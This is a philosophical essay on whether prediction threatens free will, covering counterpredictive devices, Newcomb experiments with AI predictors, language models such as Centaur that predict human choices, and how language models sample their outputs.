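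Determinism doesn't imply that anyone could do what Diana does, but the zygote argument doesn't clearly depend on that. Incompatibilists use Diana to make vivid the idea that events before Ernie's birth settled what he would do, which they think is also true of Bernie. If readers judge Ernie unfree only because Diana controls him, then her powers do matter, and we learn little about Bernie from the argument. If they judge him unfree because the past settled his act, it makes no difference whether Diana could exist.

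Torek questions whether the past settles Bernie's act the way Diana settles Ernie's. In the deterministic theories he considers, the laws work in both directions, so the exact present state of the universe implies its past as well as its future. If Bernie had left the wallet, the exact state of the universe thirty years earlier would also have been slightly different. Diana's intention would have been the same, because she would have found another way to bring about the theft.

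Torek thinks that being able to calculate a choice forward from the distant past is no more threatening to our control over it than being able to calculate it backward from the future. In his example, a woman called Alice leaves for work at 8 a.m. and stirs the air by her front door. Two weeks later, partly because of this, a particular snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second earlier, a different one would have blown away. With laws that work in both directions, you could calculate when Alice left home from the exact later state of the universe, including the snowflake. Nobody would say that this takes away her control over when she leaves.

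His argument weakens the idea that the past is fixed whatever we do. But incompatibilists can still object, as they did to David Lewis, that Bernie could leave the wallet only if the past had been different. Snowflakes don't worry people in the same way because they come later, and people ordinarily think causes come before their effects.

### What surveys can settle

Scientists or philosophers who say that perfect prediction would clash with the ordinary idea of free will are making a claim about what people think, so surveys can test it. The Jill experiments count strongly against it. Even if Rose and colleagues are right about intrusion, most readers didn't treat the scanner's success as proof that Jill was unfree. They either thought her freedom was consistent with a closed future or still thought of her future as open. The claim that determinism would leave the ordinary idea intact has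 much weaker support, since many people who seem to agree with it may not have accepted determinism for the sake of the story.

A survey can't show whether anyone is free. As Figdor and Phelan say, people could be wrong about what responsibility requires. When people agree that Jill was free, they might also mean only that nobody forced her. An incompatibilist could accept that and still deny that she had the control that blame requires.

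Figdor and Phelan conclude from their experiments that people do not treat free will as necessary for moral responsibility, although most philosophers take for granted that it is. Knobe describes another study in which people read about Dennis, whose neurological disorder completely caused the bad things he did and would have caused anyone else to do them. When they learned that he had raped several women, they still tended to hold him responsible. Anger at the crime may have affected their answers, or they may have meant something different by "responsible". Either possibility is a reason not to treat a majority's verdict as evidence for a theory of freedom.

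Surveys matter more when an argument uses people's reactions as evidence. Philosophers can test the rules in van Inwagen's consequence argument with counterexamples like the coin that nobody tosses, but the first premise of the zygote argument depends much more on our reactions to Ernie's story. If most careful readers thought he took the wallet freely, an incompatibilist would need some other reason to call him unfree.

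## A prediction told to the person it is about

The scientists who predicted Jill's votes never told her what they expected. If they had flashed "Green for Governor" on a screen outside the polling station, she might have voted for Black to annoy them. Even if strict laws governed everything in her brain, the scientists could hardly have been right every time if they had to announce each forecast to someone who wanted to defy them.

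### A box that does the opposite

Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) reduces the problem to a box with a red light and a green light. You type in a forecast of which light the box will flash, and it flashes the other one. Such a box could exist in a deterministic world, since a few lines of computer code could control it. But no forecast typed into it can come true.

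Even knowing where every particle was last week and having unlimited time to calculate wouldn't help the predictor, because her forecast is one of the causes of what the box does. To predict the flash, she must first predict what she will type. If she expects to type "red", she works out that the box will flash green, so she should type "green", but then it will flash red.

She can predict the box's output if she keeps her prediction to herself. When a colleague is about to type "red", she can write "green" on a slip of paper, put it in her pocket and be right every time.

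Ismael traces the puzzle to Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), which argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson explain that he meant this to hold whether or not physics involves chance, and however much the predictor knows. In Scriven's version, the person isn't told the forecast but works it out by copying the predictor's calculation, then does the opposite, so the outcome depends partly on who calculates faster. Ismael's box avoids this complication because it receives the forecast directly.

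Let r(f) be what someone does after hearing the forecast f. An announced forecast comes true only if r(f) = f, and mathematicians call such an f a fixed point of r. With two charities to choose from, there are only four patterns of response.

| Donor | Told "hunger relief" | Told "cancer research" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on hunger relief | Hunger relief | Hunger relief | "Hunger relief" |
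| Settled on cancer research | Cancer research | Cancer research | "Cancer research" |
| Obliging | Hunger relief | Cancer research | Either |
| Contrary | Cancer research | Hunger relief | Neither |

The box does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. But if you have a decisive reason to give to hunger relief, your friend can tell you that you will, and you will say "of course" and do it. Her announcement doesn't cause your choice, because you would have given to the same charity if she had predicted the opposite or said nothing. An obliging donor has no preference and goes along with whatever he hears, so the announcement determines his choice, and a forecaster could be right about him every time without any foresight.

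When a forecast gives odds, even a contrary person may have a fixed point. Suppose your chance of giving to hunger relief is 90% if a forecaster announces a chance of zero, and falls steadily to 30% as the announced chance rises to 100%. If the forecaster announces a chance of q, the real chance is 0.9 − 0.6q. The two are equal when q is 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 56%, so the forecaster can announce that figure and be right. There is always a fixed point when a small change in the announced odds makes only a small change in the real ones. A box that switches suddenly can still have no fixed point, for instance if it flashes red whenever the announced chance of green is above 50% and green otherwise.

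Ismael thinks our ability to defy any forecast we hear helps explain why we think we are free, and even captures the sense in which we are. But the box can defy forecasts too, and it has no reasons for anything. It matters more whether you could defy a forecast if you had a reason to.

Suppose your friend promises to send $10,000 to hunger relief if her announced forecast is wrong. If she says "hunger relief", you should now give your $1,000 to cancer research, because hungry people will get ten times as much that way. If she says "cancer research", you should give to hunger relief. You now do the opposite of whatever she forecasts, as the box does, out of the same concern that made you settled before. The compulsive hand-washer also has a fixed point, but hers doesn't change with incentives, since she would wash even if her brother offered her $10,000 to prove her husband's forecast wrong.

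### Whether I will, and whether to

A settled donor can hear a forecast, believe it and still have a choice to make. Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) explains how by separating two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose you expect to lose a tennis match. You may have asked *whether you will* lose, and answered from evidence such as your opponent's record. Or you may have asked *whether to* lose, and decided to throw the match to save your strength for a later one. You expect to lose in both cases, but you based that expectation on evidence in the first and on reasons for acting in the second.

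Believing that you will do something, however good your evidence, is not the same as deciding to do it. Hieronymi imagines a student who lets neuroscientists put a chip in her brain. They tell her that they will control her thoughts and send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her belief won't make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, they have to make her decide to walk, and she will decide because of something she likes about walking, not because of evidence that the chip works.

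Philosophers influenced by Kant often conclude that we predict from one standpoint and decide from another, and have to set our predictions aside when we decide. Levi defends a related claim in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do. The reasoning behind such views is that deliberation needs at least two options, and something you are certain you won't do hardly seems to be one.

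Hieronymi answers with what she calls happy cases, in which you are certain you will do what you think you should do. For example, you are sure you will take a job or marry your partner, and your best friend is sure for the same reasons, since you both know what you care about. You still have to accept the job, and it would be absurd to leave the offer letter unanswered just because you already knew your answer.

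Her opponent says that to decide whether to go for a walk, you must see two possible futures, one with the walk and one without. So you must regard the future as open, and you can't also regard it as certain.

Hieronymi replies that being certain of something is different from thinking it impervious to your efforts. Your eventual death is both certain and impervious. A genetic condition might have a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, which makes the outcome impervious but uncertain. In both cases it is pointless to decide whether it will happen and sensible to plan around it. Your marriage is certain but not impervious, because it will happen only if you decide to marry. Hieronymi argues that a decision requires the future to be open only in the sense that it depends on what you decide. You can accept that it does and also be certain of what you will decide.

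She adds that you can settle a question without taking both answers seriously. When you work out whether twice two is four, you rule out "no" without picturing a world in which twice two isn't four.

The opponent can still say that you are certain about the job only because you have, in effect, already decided. Hieronymi responds with a forecast made by someone else. Your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement enough to be confident too. But the decision is complicated, and you have not yet made it, because you do not yet see the reasons for adopting the way she expects you will. As you gradually come round, you need not forget what she said. If anything, you will be more impressed by how well she knows you.

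This seems right, and the idea of a fixed point helps to explain it. Your friend's forecast assumes that you will keep thinking about the child. If you took it as permission to stop, you might never decide, and she would be wrong. But if it doesn't change your reasons, you can keep believing it while you weigh them. Levi's side might answer that nobody is completely certain in such a case, and that a small doubt keeps the other option open. That may be true of most people, but it would be strange if your ability to choose depended on that doubt.

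The argument does not refute incompatibilism. An incompatibilist will reply that a future that depends on your decision is still closed if only one decision is possible.

Ismael compares deciding to asking a computer what answer is about to appear on its screen. Whatever the computer displays will be true, so it needs no evidence. Similarly, she suggests, when you ask yourself what you will decide, any answer you settle on makes itself true. This explains why you don't look for evidence about what you will choose before choosing lunch. She also thinks that people can't form stable beliefs about their own future until they have chosen, but the happy cases suggest that this claim is too strong.

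Professor Procrastinate, a stock example in this literature, knows that if he accepts an invitation to review a book, he will never write the review. Hieronymi thinks he can use this prediction sensibly by declining the invitation or making a bet that forces him to finish. But he can't treat the prediction as if it settled the matter independently of his own choice.

Hieronymi discusses two versions of a story by Stephen White about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. In one, Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress the popular crowd. In the other, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it slip later, when it would do far more harm. Both rely on the same forecast, but she condemns only the first, who uses it as an excuse to act on reasons he knows are bad.

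### Why Lloyd says there is no short cut

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) gives a different explanation for why people don't know their decisions in advance. Lloyd treats a decision-maker as a computer program that answers yes-or-no questions within a time limit, and he counts a failure to answer in time as no. He then asks whether one general method could work out every program's answer to every question within the same limit.

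If such a method exists, we can number the programs and the questions and use it to fill in a table. The first few entries might look like this.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Program 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Program 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

We can now write a contrary program that, given question 1, uses the method to find program 1's answer and gives the opposite. Given question 2, it gives the opposite of program 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal. In this table, its answers begin no, yes, no.

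If the method always finishes in time, so does the contrary program, since reversing an answer takes almost no time. The contrary program must then be in the list, say at number 500. Given question 500, it must give the opposite of program 500's answer. But it is program 500, so it would have to answer both yes and no. No such method can therefore exist, and any method that correctly predicts every program must sometimes take longer than the program it predicts. The contrary program resembles Ismael's box, but it calculates the forecast itself, like the person in Scriven's version.

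The result is stronger without a time limit. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever produce an answer.

Lloyd concludes, "You can't short cut the decision making process." He says that you generally can't find out what you will decide without deliberating or doing something at least as laborious, and that this is why most people regard themselves as free.

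The proof shows less than this slogan suggests, because it rules out only a quick method that works for *every* decision-maker. A particular person's choice may still be quick to forecast. Lloyd gives an example. For years he went to lunch with his wife at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, studied the menu for a long time and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order. Lloyd also says that, *on average*, predicting our decisions takes at least as much effort as making them. This doesn't follow from the proof, which shows only that the method is too slow in one case.

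The proof is also about the number of steps in a calculation, not the time they take. An engineer's computer might need 10% more steps than your brain to reach your decision about the charities. But if it carried out four times as many steps a second, it would predict in 1.1 seconds a decision that took you four seconds.

Lloyd's "short cut" is a way of reaching the answer with less computation than the decision takes. The shortcut model that Tononi and colleagues describe leaves out only the account of what causes what, and it may need an enormous amount of computation. The engineer could therefore have a shortcut model without having a short cut in Lloyd's sense.

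Ismael thinks Lloyd's appeal to computing is irrelevant. Even if you had a perfect, instant simulation of your own deliberation, you couldn't rely on it, because you could look at the result and do the opposite.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give another reason to doubt that speed matters. They imagine John, an emotional cook who can make thousands of breakfasts, choosing an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. The night before, scientists scanned his flat and his brain, loaded the data into a computer and locked it in a safe. When they open the safe after breakfast, the screen shows the omelette. The computer may have finished half an hour before John started thinking about breakfast, or half an hour after he ate it. Krumm and Müller argue that if the forecast threatens John's freedom in one case,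 it does so in the other.

They ask instead whether a computer that reproduces John's choices must contain something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. They conjecture that for most processes it must, but they have not proved this or even found a fully satisfactory way to state it. If they are right, a machine could reproduce all of John's choices only by going through a copy of his reasons, which would fit compatibilism well. A friend could predict John's breakfast correctly on most mornings with much less than a copy of his reasons.

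Tononi and colleagues object that arguments like Lloyd's provide "freedom from predictability, not freedom of choice". Your reasons could have played no part in a decision even if nobody could calculate it. The objection is sound, but Lloyd claims less than they suggest. He presents his proof as an explanation of the *impression* of free will, and says an incompatibilist may take it to explain an illusion. He suggests that a phone's operating system could meet his criteria for believing itself free, since it can't compute what it will do next without running its programs. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) also does not infer agency from the difficulty of computing what something will do.

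### Aaronson's sealed envelope

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that unpredictability is not the same as free will, but he thinks free will requires it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he does not dispute that a person can be free in a world of impersonal laws. He denies that she could be free if someone actually built a machine that predicted all her choices and she could check its predictions afterwards.

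He isn't reassured by the puzzle about announced forecasts, because the machine's owner can put each prediction in a sealed envelope and let Alice open it after she has acted. If the predictions were always right, he thinks, her idea of herself would change as much as if she had known them in advance. He isn't reassured by Lloyd's proof either, because Alice's predictor needs only slightly more computing power than Alice.

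Aaronson would also count a person as fully mechanical if their choices were random but came with exact odds, as the decay of a radium atom does. The freedom he has in mind requires that nobody could learn enough about a person, without destroying them, to give reliable odds on what they will do, even with any technology the laws of physics allow. He considers it an open scientific question whether people are like this. The answer may depend on whether brains amplify microscopic quantum details that nobody can copy without disturbing them.

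He cares about how accurate a prediction is and how early it comes. Years ago he wrote a simple program that asked people to press G or H as unpredictably as they could, and it guessed the next key about 70% of the time without a brain scanner. So he doesn't see predictions that are somewhat better than chance as a threat. Forecasts that were right 99% of the time, a full minute ahead, would worry him much more.

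Aaronson asks why, if a machine could predict someone completely, we shouldn't admit that we know what explains that person's choices. A compatibilist can admit it, since the explanation of the donor's choices includes his readiness to switch charities for a good reason. Aaronson doesn't say why knowing this should make the donor less free.

Aaronson's other reason is his claim that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of you from a second copy of you. This makes the envelope less sinister in one way, because the machine would be right only as a result of something just like you weighing your reasons. But it also raises the question of which copy you are, and Aaronson uses a well-known puzzle to show that the answer could affect what you ought to do.

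### Newcomb's problem with three dollars

William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. A predictor that has never been wrong offers you two closed boxes, one of which contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and doesn't tell you what it foresaw.

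You can argue that taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking one, because your choice can't change what is already inside. You can also argue that everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Newcomb would have taken one box, and asked "why fight a God-like being?" Aaronson would also take one, because if the predictor works by running a copy of you, you might be that copy, and then your choice would decide what goes into the box.

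In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the puzzle into an experiment with small sums of real money. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were final, but not what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was. In fact, the researchers, not the AI, had set the "predictions" in advance. The four studies had 1,305 participants in total.

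In the first two studies, a comparison group heard that a random device had decided what was in Box B. In the third, people read stories with the same structure. In one story, a company had already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, and they had to choose whether to accept an interview with another company. Declining the interview corresponds to taking only Box B.

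| Study | People | Took only Box B, without an AI | Took only Box B, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: picture of a wheel or a robot | 200 | 26% | 41% |
| 2: no interaction beforehand | about 300 | 15.3% | 45% |
| 2: trial draws, or a chat with the AI | about 300 | 15.3% | 42% |
| 3: stories | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% |

In the first two studies combined, facing the AI multiplied the odds of leaving the guaranteed dollar behind by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). About 43% of the people who faced the AI left the dollar. Naito and Shirado estimate that this lowered total earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, compared with everyone taking both boxes. The loss is smallest if the AI always fills Box B, because people who leave the dollar get $3 instead of $4, and largest if it always leaves Box B empty, because they get nothing instead of $1.

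The effect is not specific to AI. When a human expert made the prediction in the stories, 36.6% gave up the certain benefit, more than with the AI. The chat also made no difference, although the chatbot asked personal questions and finished by hinting that it knew what the person would do. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes an older experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which the supposed predictor had people's answers to dozens of earlier questions. By contrast, many of Naito and Shirado's participants gave up a dollar even though the AI had apparently learned nothing about them.

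Naito and Shirado think these participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had already predicted. That can be reasonable if the AI is accurate enough. If it is right with probability p, someone who reasons this way expects $3p from taking Box B alone and $1 + $3(1 − p) from taking both, so Box B alone is better only when p is above two-thirds. But participants in the second study guessed on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both. Those who took one box didn't clearly trust the AI more than those who took both, so belief in its accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

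Some participants seem to have been trying to outwit the AI. One wrote that after the chat they expected it to predict the cautious choice, taking both boxes, so they took only Box B. Ismael's box would also do the opposite of what was predicted, but here that is a mistake, because Box B would be empty if the AI had made that prediction. Naito and Shirado say that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. This is probably too high, since it includes people like these, and between 15% and 26% took only Box B even when a random device had filled it.

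In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last. As more people learned to take both, the AI's predictions came true more often. Its accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its policy never changed. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler description is that people stopped taking only Box B because it kept turning out to be empty, and they might have done the same no matter who decided what went in it.

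The argument that your friend's forecast leaves you free assumed that she kept it to herself. In this experiment, just hearing that a forecast existed changed what many people did, while their beliefs about free will and determinism had no detectable effect on their choices. Most of them were still responding to what they took to be a reason, that an AI might have predicted their choice, although this was false and the researchers had told them it. Nobody had predicted anything, so any influence on the participants came from what they believed about prediction, and would have been the same if their choices had been impossible to predict.

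## A language model trained to predict human choices

Some language models, unlike the AI in Naito and Shirado's experiment, predict what particular people will choose, without any access to their brains. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama, a language model from Meta, on 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The extra training added only 0.15% to Llama's parameter count and took about five days on one chip.

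The researchers wrote out each person's session in plain English and called the collection Psych-101. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions and then, for each tree, describes how leafy and branchy it is, which key the person pressed to plant or reject it, and how many points the person won or missed. To predict a choice, Centaur takes the transcript up to the next key press and gives each possible key a probability.

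Centaur predicts what you will do from your situation and your past choices, so it is more like your old friend than the engineer who simulates your neurons. But its record of you goes back only to the start of the session.

### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to the person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. For example, the score is 0.22 (−ln 0.8) if Centaur gave an 80% probability to the key someone pressed, and 2.30 if it gave that key 10%.

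Centaur's average score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for older models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Since e^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to what the person actually did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
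| A game with three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems from a law school admission test | 19% | 15% | None available |

The game in the second row involved magic carpets, while the versions in the training data involved spaceships. Psych-101 contained no three-machine games and no studies of logical reasoning, so the tasks in the last two rows differ more from those Centaur was trained on.

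Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the older models did in all but one experiment, though its average lead was modest. The comparison put the older models at a disadvantage, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately. Here each older model used the same parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adjust to each person using their earlier choices in the transcript.

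### Taking away the instructions

People in these experiments choose partly based on what the instructions ask them to do. Several critics tested whether Centaur's forecasts also depend on the instructions, or only on statistical patterns in people's choices, such as a tendency to press the same key twice in a row. They call reliance on such patterns a shortcut, which is different from the shortcut model that Tononi and colleagues describe.

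*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur still beat the older models when the transcript contained no task. In other tests, it fell behind them when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered transcripts of four tasks. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, and a third kept only the keys people had pressed. Centaur still beat the older models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two tasks in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

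The first two results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A transcript without instructions still shows which trees earned points, so much of the task is easy to infer. The order to output J is misleading, but the transcript also shows the person pressing other keys, so anyone forecasting that person's choices would be right to disregard the order. The keys-only result is harder to dismiss. But Centaur's forecasts were significantly worse after every change, so they depended partly on the text that Liu and Ding removed.

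Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models they had trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, they kept the layout of the transcripts but replaced what people saw, and what happened after each choice, with generic placeholders. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made the forecasts worse than chance. Choice history alone therefore can't account for these models' accuracy. The percentage may exaggerate how much the models depend on the task, though. A model that only lacked information could still match chance by giving every option equal odds, so forecasts worse than chance suggest that the unfamiliar text also disrupted the models' predictions.

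These researchers all changed what went into a model, so their results show what the forecasts depend on. The people's choices may have depended on something else. Even if Centaur used only the order of earlier key presses, the volunteers could still have chosen each tree for a reason.

### Predicting without explaining

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that a model can predict behaviour successfully without explaining it. They also report that Centaur produces wildly implausible behaviour in response to simple manipulations or absurd instructions, because it lacks the basic limits of a human mind.

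Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones, but researchers could train a model like Centaur on data with that pattern. Binz and colleagues had found that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial ones only 35% of the time. This shows that the finished model fits people better than it fits those artificial players, but Orr and colleagues object to the method, which could produce a model of almost any regular behaviour.

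Different processes can also give the same forecasts. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on it. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that Centaur works the way a human mind does.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make a series of choices by itself, rather than predict a person's next choice from the record of their actual choices. In one game, the first of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swap after 50 turns. A simple learning model that stood in for a player moved to the better machine after the swap. Centaur predicted this model's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched.

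Binz and colleagues had run similar tests themselves, with better results. In another slot-machine game, Centaur playing alone scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. But the game was designed to reveal that people explore more when they have more turns left, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not do this.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that Centaur predicted choices in new tasks better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The paper does not answer the critics point by point, but this result means Centaur must have learned something that carries over to other experiments, which could include general habits such as repetition. But only three of Oh and Gobet's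 fourteen models predicted choices in new experiments better than the best model without such training.

The 2025 paper also partly answers the complaint about explanation, since Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help find an explanation. People in one experiment chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. As a formal rule, this fitted the choices much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A new rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings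 and the experts' reliability scored 71.7.

The explanation here is the new rule, which anyone can read. Centaur's predictions showed where the old rule failed. The new rule also refers to things a person could give as reasons, such as "the best expert liked it".

### How predictable one person is

In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested several general language models after adding facts about each participant to the transcripts, such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. The facts made almost no difference, changing the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

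Much longer records give better results, at least for surveys. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes "digital twins", models that answer new questions as a particular person would. In a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, twins based on interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to a social survey 86% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later, an interval reported in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each person, and its twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people answering the same questions again. These figures imply that people were about 82% consistent, so the twins had less room for improvement than 71.7% suggests.

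A model can predict choices accurately without distinguishing one person from another. If 80% of people would return a lost wallet, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time without using any information about you in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in predictions of personality questionnaires. Many models had low average errors because their predictions stayed close to typical scores, and only a few cases showed clear signs of individual prediction.

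The newest of these systems, Chiron, works from someone's questionnaire answers, essays or social media posts. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained it to estimate 109 traits, such as anxiety and conscientiousness, and to predict answers withheld from it. Across 29 kinds of data, it was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general models. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, so random guessing would score below 50%. But most of the data come from questionnaires, so the results mostly measure how well Chiron predicts what people say about themselves rather than what they do.

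Models like these can also help estimate how regular people's choices are. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models performed almost equally well on new people in experiments they had been trained on, even though the largest had over twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. They typically assigned a probability of 58% to 60% to the choice a person actually made, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the last. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models are close to a noise ceiling, the best any model could do given the randomness in people's responses.

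This ceiling depends on what the transcripts contain. They don't record whether a volunteer was tired or suddenly remembered a similar tree in her garden, and a forecaster who knew such things might do better. Oh and Gobet also accept that the ceiling may come from their training method. So the remaining unpredictability is no evidence that the choices were undetermined.

### Two forecasts of a donor's gifts

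Suppose a woman gives $50 each month to one of two food charities, North or South. North provides four meals per dollar and South provides three. Over 40 months she gives to North 38 times. In the other two months, which are consecutive, she gives to South because a colleague is collecting for it.

Two models each predict 38 of her 40 choices correctly. The first uses her reasons and always predicts that she will choose the charity that provides more meals per dollar. It is wrong in the two months of the collection. The second uses her habits and always predicts that she will choose the same charity as the month before. It is wrong when she switches to South and when she switches back to North.

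South then finds a cheaper supplier and tells her it can now provide six meals per dollar. The first model predicts South and the second predicts North. She switches to South and stays with it.

| Period | Months | Reasons model right | Habits model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| The month of the change | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Afterwards | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The habits model is right in 19 of the last 20 months. That is the same 95% accuracy as before, even though it failed in the only month when her reason for choosing changed. If she had kept giving to North, we would have kept the habits model instead, and we would have had evidence that the number of meals mattered less to her than she supposed.

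One switch could be a coincidence, since the colleague might have started collecting again. To check, a researcher could choose at random which donors hear South's news. If the donors who hear it switch and the others don't, the news caused the switch.

The first 40 months could not have shown which model was right, because North provided more meals throughout. A language model trained on those months might learn either rule, and more months like them would not help to distinguish the two. Psych-101 is more informative about such differences because psychologists often deliberately vary the options and rewards.

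Anyone can type South's news into a transcript and ask a language model what the donor would do, but the answer would only be another forecast. To check it, someone would still have to give the real donor the news.

Ye and colleagues made this kind of check for groups of people. They used Chiron to predict the results of 15 experiments left out of its training, in which different groups read different scenarios. It got the direction of the difference right in 90.5% of comparisons. Its average error in predicting the size of an effect was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 or more for the general models. An error of 0.22 is still as large as many real effects in psychology. The earlier training data of Chiron's underlying language model might also have included some of the published results, but the same is true of the general models, which did far worse.

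Most of the evidence that the scenarios affected people's average response comes from the experiments. Chiron's predictions also support this claim, because they remained accurate when researchers changed what people read. Their success shows that the effects follow a pattern general enough to predict in new cases, but it doesn't show which consideration influenced any one person.

A causal claim of this kind also doesn't require a description of the mechanism. Gessell, Stanley and colleagues argue in *Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience* that models of how brain regions are connected can guide treatment even if nobody can explain the underlying mechanism. In the same way, we could learn that the number of meals affects the donor's choice without knowing how her brain turns that number into a decision. Orr and colleagues want a mechanism because they want a theory of the mind,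 but a compatibilist who asks whether reasons affect choices doesn't need one.

But she needs more than one changed reason. The donor's switch to South shows that she responds to the number of meals, but not that she would respond to evidence of fraud or a sick sister's request. An incompatibilist can also object, as she did to the altered simulations of your brain, that the situation is slightly different each time.

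A habits model can predict well because someone has little control. In the ten changed circumstances described earlier for the compulsive hand-washer, the forecast "she will wash, as usual" is right nine times and fails only when the house is on fire. For the man who gives to a hunger charity every December, the forecast "he will give to it, as usual" is right only twice.

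## An AI system whose choice can be computed in advance

Suppose you ask a language model which of two food charities, North or South, should get $50. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute its answer before you see it. This is routine with language models but still a thought experiment with human brains.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the computer combines the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, with all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Suppose "North" gets 70% and "South" gets 30%. A program then draws a number between 0 and 1, and writes "North" if the number is below 0.7 and "South" otherwise. A formula calculates this number from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same draw. If the draw is 0.82, everyone who runs this model on this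 question with this seed gets "South". At a setting called temperature zero, the program skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

In practice, two runs can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If you keep only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when you add from left to right, but 1,010 when you add the fours first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server usually handles several people's requests together, and that the size of this batch can change the order in which it adds. A different type of chip can change the order too. The effect on the probabilities is tiny and changes the choice only when two tokens are almost tied, but a changed token becomes part of the input for every later one.

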